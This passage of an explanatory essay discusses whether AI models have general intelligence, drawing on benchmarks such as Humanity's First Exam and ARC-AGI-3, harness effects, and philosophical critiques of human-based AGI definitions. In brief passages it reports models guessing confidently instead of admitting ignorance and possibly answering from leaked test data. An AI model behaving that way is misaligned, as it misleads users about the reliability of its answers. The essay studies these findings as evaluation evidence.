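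Their best evidence of a difference in process comes from a study of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched. When the evidence about a source was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the prompt pointed out the uncertainty. The researchers found this weakness by observing the models' behaviour, so it is a reason for testers to examine confidence as well as answers. It does not support the idea that a system could match people in every respect and still lack intelligence.

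Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of companies see meaningful returns. These figures depend on how quickly companies reorganise their work, so they could be low even if the AI were highly capable. They also play down the mathematical problems that LLMs had solved by early 2026, because some had stayed open only for lack of people trying them. That may have been reasonable then, but it does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which many mathematicians have tried to solve.

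They are more persuasive when they argue that a high score may not mean what it appears to. They cite research on medical AI in which models kept giving accurate answers after testers removed information needed to answer the question, but became unreliable when testers made small changes to the question. If a doctor made the right diagnosis from a scan that nobody had shown her, her colleagues would suspect that she had seen the answers, and would want to watch her with a new patient before trusting her score.

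## What do the uneven abilities of current models show?

Current AI models have what researchers call a jagged profile: they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy. A person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, but nobody can safely assume the same of a model. Some critics take the failures as evidence that the models lack general intelligence. Other researchers think any mind would look jagged on a test written by a different kind of mind.

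### The consultants' experiment

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and advice on how to prompt it. Some consultants had to develop and market a new product, a job with 18 parts. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality.

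The other consultants received a business case that the researchers had designed to defeat GPT-4, which required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the limit of AI's abilities as an uneven frontier. Tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

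The researchers chose the business case because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the result shows why uneven abilities cause trouble for users. Many of the participants, who were skilled professionals doing their usual kind of work, could not tell that the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

### The profile at the end of 2026

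On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

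Four days after Alpöge's announcement, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported how 18 models did on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The Google researchers started with questions that at least one of five older models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and surprising for a leading model to fail, a quality they call "shock value". They then wrote three variations of each question, making 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the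 logic.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter rule gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. Under that rule, the same five models averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

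GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try. If its mistakes were spread randomly and evenly over the exam, its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It did so for 92.4% of families, so its mistakes must cluster in a few of them. Yet all five leading models solved every family at least some of the time. They seem to have the abilities that the exam covers, but a few of those abilities are unreliable.

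The exam is weaker evidence that the best models are worse than people at easy tasks. At least three out of four human raters had to answer the original question in each family correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The five leading models scored higher, even though the questions were selected because earlier models had got them wrong. If mistakes were spread evenly, a person as accurate as the raters would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time, although people's mistakes probably cluster too. The best models' errors are striking for where they occur, since a person who can't count four mugs is rarely gifted at mathematics.

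Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. Pictures appeared in 58% of the questions, which explains part of the imbalance but probably not all of it. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests that the models often start from a wrong impression of the picture, in which case more reasoning is of little use.

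Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, so their selection might have created the weakness they found. *HumanSightBench* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It introduced 2,876 questions about pictures and established, independently of how models performed, that people found them easy. It still found consistent weaknesses in the models, but it adds that such failures do not by themselves show what caused them.

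Models also differ in how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with difficult factual questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

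These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers and admits ignorance 164 times, while the one with a rate of 4% gives only 16 wrong answers. A model could achieve a low rate by being too cautious, and the firm ran some models at different levels of effort. Still, the range is hard to reconcile with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view that LLMs are forced to sound confident. Some LLMs rarely guess, so guessing seems to depend on how a company trains its model.

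### One model with two scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another has mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate. The player has to explore, predict what each action will do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Before releasing the benchmark, its makers tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom they had not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

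ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is human-based, but it concerns learning, while most others concern what a system can already do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even on games it eventually solved. But with one set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

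The test set-up makes a very large difference to a model's results. Researchers run the model inside other software, called a harness, which controls its tools and what it remembers between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In an adapted harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software summarises the history when it gets too long.

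| Model | More limited set-up | Fuller set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize's results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The higher Claude score comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which the Strands Agents software team advertises its own harness. That score is harder to compare with the others because the team does not say which set of games it used.

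GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning its testers allowed. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning. Its main difficulty in the standard harness therefore seems to have been retaining what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn over time when the harness discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation.

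If a different doctor took over after every decision in a hospital, knowing only what the last one wrote down, patients would get worse treatment. An inspector would be wrong to blame the doctors' knowledge of medicine, and would learn more by improving the handover and seeing what changed.

Both set-ups have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI points out that its models keep their reasoning in training and in its products. The people who played the games also kept their memories between moves, so in this respect the adapted harness gives a fairer comparison with them. But the lower score is also informative, because a person who knew she was about to forget everything would try to leave herself good notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently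 still does this rather badly.

GPT-6.2 Astra learns unfamiliar games very well when it can keep its reasoning and less well when it has to rely on notes, so it would be misleading to call it simply good or bad at learning them. A profile describes a system under particular conditions, and some of its low points may disappear when engineers change only the surrounding software. Anyone who cites a low point as evidence that a model lacks general intelligence should first check whether the model or the software is responsible.

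As ARC Prize warned, even a full score does not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of life has neither. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the results were impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected the model to have more trouble with open-ended tasks.

The results of a public contest are another reason to be cautious about what ARC-AGI-3 scores show. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness. The conditions were different, so this does not show that the team's system is the better player. But the team reached that score with a system it entered in a contest for these games, so the score alone can't show that a system is competent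 at much else.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that people find the jagged profile puzzling because they hold a mistaken picture of intelligence, which the paper calls the linear model. In this model, every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on a single scale. AI begins as narrow AI below the human level, passes through human-level AGI and continues to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the linear model in the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the term "superintelligence" and who wrote of machines reaching "approximate parity" with people and then surpassing humanity as a whole.

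They make three charges against human-level intelligence as a standard. One is that it shifts. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, then decided chess was not enough. John McCarthy is supposed to have complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." But people had a good reason to change their minds about chess. They had assumed that only a generally intelligent being could play brilliantly, and chess programs proved them wrong. Doctors likewise stop using a test when they find healthy people often fail it. The charge is fairer against critics who revise the standard after every success but can't explain what was wrong with the old one.

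Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say the standard is vague, because nobody knows exactly how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. GPT-5's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist is an example, since it depended heavily on the method of averaging.

Finally, they argue, a little more cautiously, that the standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so choosing humans over apes as the standard needs a reason. Humans learn languages easily, but they are poor at abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once. They would also fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in midair. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge people by how well they communicate through echolocation, and people may be equally unfair when they judge machines by human abilities. Someone who wants AI to do human work has a practical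 reason to test it on human tasks. An AI that does well on them can be called useful, but general intelligence may be something wider.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not be fully satisfied even with a fixed, precise and unbiased standard. Like the pluralists who see intelligence as a collection of capacities, they doubt that there is one thing to measure. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general as the range of goals and environments grows.

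They call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. Both terms are relative, like "foreigner", so an intelligence that is strange to one group may be familiar to another. It can also behave in familiar ways but have strange inner workings. They point out that Turing's imitation game tests only whether a machine's conversation is familiar. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far because it has no body that must find food, shares no evolutionary history with animals, and has goals that come from its makers.

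They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who classes chatbots as "savant systems", with superhuman skill in some areas and serious weaknesses in others. Such a system might become superintelligent without ever being much like a person. To pass through a stage where it only equalled an ordinary adult at every task, it would have to get worse at what it did best. Schneider therefore warns that people who wait for human-like AI as a sign that superintelligence is coming might not notice its arrival.

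Some people at the companies building AI hold similar views. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thinks that machine and human intelligence cannot be compared directly on a single scale. Burnell and colleagues drew their list of ten faculties from research on people, but they think it likely that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines and that machines will have cognitive processes that people lack.

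Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and suggest abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument doesn't seem to support going that far. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If that comparison is sound, researchers can also say that GPT-6.2 Astra is far more general than a chess program, however strange both are.

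### What does a silly mistake prove?

Researchers have long looked for errors that make AI look foolish. They can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gives an absurd answer. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such programs had not learned the real concepts, and compared the programs to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

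In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues concluded instead that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the photographs that people couldn't see. The programs had learned something about the world, though not what their makers had expected. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to optical illusions. People who misjudge the lengths of two lines are still considered generally intelligent, even if their mistake might seem ridiculous to a creature that saw the lines correctly.

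Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle shows only that a system has a blind spot, unless intelligence is measured on a linear scale, where the mistake would be enough to place the system far below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to successes, such as a high score on an IQ test. Their reasoning covers only single tasks and small groups of tasks, so a system that failed at most things would still have little claim to general intelligence.

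Kelly and colleagues' requirement of "shock value" uses humans as the standard, because a failure is shocking when people expect two abilities to go together, and they base that expectation on other people. An LLM could write a similar exam for humans, with tasks such as repeating a page exactly after one reading or putting a paragraph into Welsh, Thai and Finnish in under a minute. Nearly everyone would fail, and the failures would be as surprising if expectations were based on LLMs instead.

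Looking for errors is still useful. An engineer looks for cracks in a bridge because people will drive over it, and she does not need a theory of what makes something a bridge. A hospital that wants to use a model to read scans should care a lot about which scans the model misreads, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

### Lessons from babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers could learn how to test unfamiliar minds from psychologists who study babies and animals. Like an LLM, a baby or an animal may succeed or fail for reasons an adult human would not guess. She sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture at a major AI conference. They include distrusting one's own tendency to see human qualities in other creatures, testing rival explanations, and studying errors as closely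 as successes.

Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify composers by tapping his hoof. People suspected a trick, but Hans could perform even when his trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these signals even when he tried.

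Another of Mitchell's examples begins with a 2007 experiment in which researchers showed babies a puppet show where one shape helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, so the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies preferred the shape that had pushed it down. The original researchers objected to details of the new experiment. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

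Mitchell and her collaborators have used similar methods on AI. In one study, they gave models and people puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" They then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. This suggests the models had relied partly on familiar letter sequences.

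In another study, Mitchell's group asked models to solve puzzles made of coloured grids and to explain the rule they had used. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Because the models received the colours as numbers, one model based its rule on the size of the numbers, which was irrelevant to the puzzle. Judging the models only by their share of correct grids would therefore overestimate how well they understood the ideas behind the puzzles.

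Scores can also be too low. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists have argued that younger babies know this but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements to reach it. Psychologists call this the difference between competence and performance. When Mitchell's group showed models the grid puzzles as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but could not work out the size of the grid. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 may be another example.

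Companies have since replaced the models Mitchell tested, and newer ones may well do better on the same puzzles. This turnover also makes her proposal harder to carry out, since few models stay in use long enough for a debate like the one about the puppets. But a good experimental design can outlast the model it was made for. Kelly and colleagues already follow part of her advice by repeating and varying each question. Mitchell wants conferences to value this kind of repetition, which reviewers often dismiss as lacking novelty.

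### When does a gap matter?

Mitchell's methods help decide between the two readings of a jagged profile. If a student solves difficult equations but cannot say which of two numbers is larger, her teacher would reasonably suspect that she copied the answers, because comparing numbers is part of understanding the equations. A model's correct grid is similarly suspect when the model explains it with an irrelevant rule. If enough of a model's successes turned out like this, critics would be right that its apparent breadth was an illusion.

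Miscounting mugs in a picture casts no such doubt on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer has checked line by line. A blind mathematician may be unable to count the mugs, and nobody thinks she lacks general intelligence. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam are visual, so they are rather weak evidence that the best models lack general intelligence. They matter more to someone deciding what to use a model for. The model is also worse off than the blind mathematician in one way, because she knows that she can't see the mugs.

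A gap in a system's abilities does less harm when the system can recognise it. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the wrong problem would have lost little if it had warned them that the problem was beyond its abilities. When a model indicates that it does not know an answer, its user can look elsewhere, so the difference between guessing 4% and 59% of the time may matter more in an office than a few points on a mathematics benchmark.

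Small gaps can also grow in long tasks. If a model has an independent 3% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will probably have made at least one by the 23rd step. One mistake may be enough to spoil the result, but a coding agent can do much better if it notices and repairs its errors.

The inability to learn from experience is more serious than any of these, because it prevents a system from closing its other gaps. A new bookkeeper who misreads her employer's invoices can be good at the job within a month if someone corrects her. If she forgot every correction overnight, she would keep misreading them, however good she was at accounting. Her employer could write her a list of instructions, but somebody would have to keep adding to it, and she would have to recognise when each instruction applied.

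An inability to learn on the job is better evidence against general intelligence than a weakness at counting objects, because general intelligence is supposed to cover new situations as well as familiar ones, and nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything it will meet. GPT-6.2 Astra's full score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing. An employer would also want to know whether it could still use what it had learned a month later, after working on other things.

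## Why do critics reject the human mind as the standard?

Critics of human-based definitions doubt that comparing a system with people can establish whether it has general intelligence. An employer can still reasonably compare a model with a human bookkeeper, because a bookkeeper would otherwise do the job. Some critics argue that people are not general themselves, or that "human" is too vague to serve as a standard. Others think that comparing machines with people biases the judge, or that AGI is the wrong goal. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the rest.

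### Are people general?

In December 2025 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". According to Columbia Engineering, he had already said in a talk at Columbia that he hated the term AGI. He argued that people can only consider problems they can imagine, so they overlook all the others.

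In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), consider two reasons for calling people general. An ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, recognise objects and think abstractly, and people can also train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues call both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

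The critics' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. An ordinary computer program can beat him, and writing one is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. LeCun attributes people's weakness at chess to brains having too little memory to search through many possible sequences of moves. Evolution equipped people to see and move around, so these tasks are easy for people, but they are hard for computers. The reverse is true of chess, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox.

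Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which no person can do. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but called brains "extremely general". His use of "general" matches ordinary English, in which a general store sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

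One of Hassabis's arguments is that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure a program can describe. He concludes that brains and models could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. This standard is too low for general intelligence, because a home computer from the 1980s could run the same learning programs if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument also implies that the AI models of 2025 were already general, yet a month later Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. He could answer that they were general but below the human level, but then whether a system is AGI would depend on a comparison with people, which is not part of the theory of Turing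 machines.

His argument about chess is better. People invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of what people can do with the limited memory and time they actually have.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, under those limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true. For example, ten yes-or-no features can describe 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of object, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) ways to sort those kinds into two groups, and no one could learn more than a minute share of them. But almost all of these ways of sorting follow no pattern, and nobody has a reason to learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their own definition, so it seems fair to exclude them here too. Among useful tasks, the human range looks wide, although it has gaps. Some blind people find their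 way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, but nobody does this as well as a bat. A machine that did would get no credit for the extra skill under a definition that only requires it to match people.

### A replacement based on speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of AGI should meet three requirements. It should be feasible, meaning that someone could build the system it describes. It should be consistent, meaning that the intelligence it describes as general must be general. It should also be assessable, so that researchers can measure progress. Goldfeder and colleagues find a fault in every definition they list.

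| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Source | Fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent, because human cognition is not general |
| Does nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Hassabis | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Acquires new skills efficiently | Chollet | Inconsistent, because Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
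| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Inconsistent, because it covers only paid work; not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |
| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above the human level | DeepMind's levels | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible, because "wide" includes every computable environment |

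The critics list OpenAI's wording twice, with a different fault each time, and once credit it to DeepMind's researchers by mistake. All their charges of inconsistency depend on taking "general" to mean something close to "universal", so anyone who accepts Hassabis's distinction between the two can dismiss them.

The argument that general systems are infeasible relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, because assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others. But most possible problems have no pattern, like most of the 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort objects. The real world has regularities, so a method that exploits them can work well on a very wide range of real problems.

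Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to outperform general systems in practice. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialists could. They may be right about laundry, but Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified as correct, with Claude, a model that also drafts letters and writes software. No program built only for mathematics had managed it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts, but this makes their prediction hard to test, since any large model may contain such parts.

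Some critics want researchers to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure how quickly it learns new skills instead of listing the skills it already has. This approach has an advantage because nobody can list every skill in advance, and a system that learns quickly can fill its own gaps.

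Speed of learning is hard to measure. A tester could count hours, examples or electricity, and would also have to decide how well a system must perform to count as having learned. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in two hours and Welsh in ten, while another learns bookkeeping in ten and Welsh in two. To rank them, the tester must decide how much each skill matters. A system that learned Welsh in training would need no time, so its score would not measure how fast it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but testers of SAI would also have to keep choosing new ones.

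SAI is still a human-based definition, and a demanding one. It uses human performance as the threshold for everything people can do, then adds other useful tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", but presumably they mean useful to people. Their dispute with Hassabis is therefore largely about the word "general". LeCun believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence, but would prefer to call the goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

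### Which human?

People differ in upbringing, culture, schooling and the tools they use, and nobody has settled which tasks to include in the comparison, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow. Majumdar (2026) therefore concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no definite meaning. He calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" that cannot be the basis of a theoretical definition.

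Majumdar's alternative is to attach every claim of generality to a stated set of tasks, a scoring rule and a budget of resources. In the simplest case, a system's generality is its average score,

*G* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s* is its score on each kind of task and *p* is the share of tasks that are of that kind. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on desk work and 0.3 on work with the hands, while a typical person scores 0.6 on both. If 80% of the tasks are desk work, the system averages 0.78 and beats the person. If only 20% are desk work, it averages 0.42 and loses. Neither the system nor the person has changed.

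He also argues that a very small change in the tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. Whether this is worrying depends on what "small" means. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, a system's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system just above the pass mark could fail. If the tester changes every task slightly, the score can fall much further, as it did when researchers shuffled the alphabet in Mitchell's letter puzzles. This is a good reason to vary test questions, but the same reason applies equally to tests that have nothing to do with humans.

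Aguilera Briones finds three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. OpenAI's charter is somewhat better because it refers to human workers in paid occupations, but it doesn't specify the quality of the work, the amount of supervision or the cost.

These details affect forecasts too. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same odds for the full automation of labour by 2116. AI progress may have made both forecasts out of date, but a gap of 69 years between such similar milestones suggests that "better than human workers" has no single clear meaning, even for experts.

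The rule about tools may be the hardest to choose. A person who can use the latest model can at least copy its answers, so the model could hardly ever outperform her. But a person without pen and paper will do worse than a pocket calculator at long division. DeepMind's researchers propose giving the people and the AI system the same tools, which avoids both extremes.

A vague comparison can become an exact standard. James Watt compared his steam engines with horses, which vary a lot in strength, and set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute. Engineers can now rate an engine in horsepower without testing a horse. DeepMind's proposed sample of adults with at least a high-school education could supply similar figures for cognitive tasks. The standard would need many figures instead of one, and they would have to be dated, because average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly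 three points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

Once testers had fixed these figures, they would no longer need people in order to run the test. Aguilera Briones accepts that a standard need not be human and could be an absolute level of capability. Majumdar is therefore right that "human-level" is incomplete, but a careful definition can supply the missing details.

### Does comparison with people bias the judge?

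Researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, which means crediting a machine with human qualities without good evidence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of the opposite mistake, judging machines by human standards without good reason.

Some critics describe a mistake they call "auxiliary oversight", in which a tester assumes that a model that fails a test must lack the ability in question, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject much earlier in the sentence. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did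 as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

Mitchell's letter puzzles may be another case. Webb and colleagues replied that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. On this account, the models could reason by analogy but got puzzles wrong because they miscounted.

Too little time to compute can also hide an ability. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars" because something was too big. With only a few repetitions, the model's best guess was that the jars were too big, but with more it correctly chose the glow sticks.

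This kind of defence could excuse any failure, just as a student can blame nerves for every bad mark. Testers can check the excuse by removing the suspected obstacle and changing nothing else. Lampinen did this with his examples, and ARC Prize does something similar for memory with its two test set-ups.

A good explanation for a failed test may do less to support a claim about general intelligence than a claim about one ability. If a model failed a test of analogy because it counts poorly, it may still be good at analogies, but a definition of general intelligence that covers a wide range of tasks has to account for the poor counting. The explanation helps the model's case more when the test itself created the obstacle, as it did when only the people received training.

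Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", which is concluding that a model lacks a real ability because it succeeds by a different method from the one people use. In their example, a model that had learned a method for adding any two numbers would be competent at addition, even if no person had ever added that way. A model that had merely memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it could not deal with new ones.

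Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. This method worked on sums it had not seen, although no child learns arithmetic this way. For part of its training, the network had already formed the general method, but memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums. A careless tester could therefore have wrongly concluded at that stage that the network couldn't add, and later that it wasn't really adding because its method wasn't human.

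Human assumptions can affect how engineers build models as well as how they judge them. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for LLMs were common and becoming more so. They identify five assumptions behind these terms, including that LLMs must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them with tests meant for people. The frequency of these terms doesn't show that they have hindered research, and Ibrahim and Cheng accept that the assumptions are often useful. But Geiping's model is a good example of an alternative to reasoning in natural language, because it improved its answer about the glow sticks without writing out any reasoning.

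### Is AGI the wrong goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI as an aim for the whole field. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term and assume that they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
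| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims difficult to refute | Describing a model that links objects to their visual context as having "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice about values as purely technical | Definitions of "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal, whatever its merits | Competing for the top score on a benchmark |
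| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Papers that promise generality without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Communities and other disciplines have no say in the goal | Claims that AI will replace experts, made without consulting them |

The history of AI gives critics a reason to distrust a single goal. For decades most researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's LLMs, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. If everyone had worked on expert systems, nobody would have developed deep learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once and give more people a say in choosing them.

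Some critics admit they can't rule out that AGI only needs a better definition. DeepMind's levels of AGI, for instance, separate some disagreements about what AGI is from disagreements about its risks. But these critics point out that people often adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field around one vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

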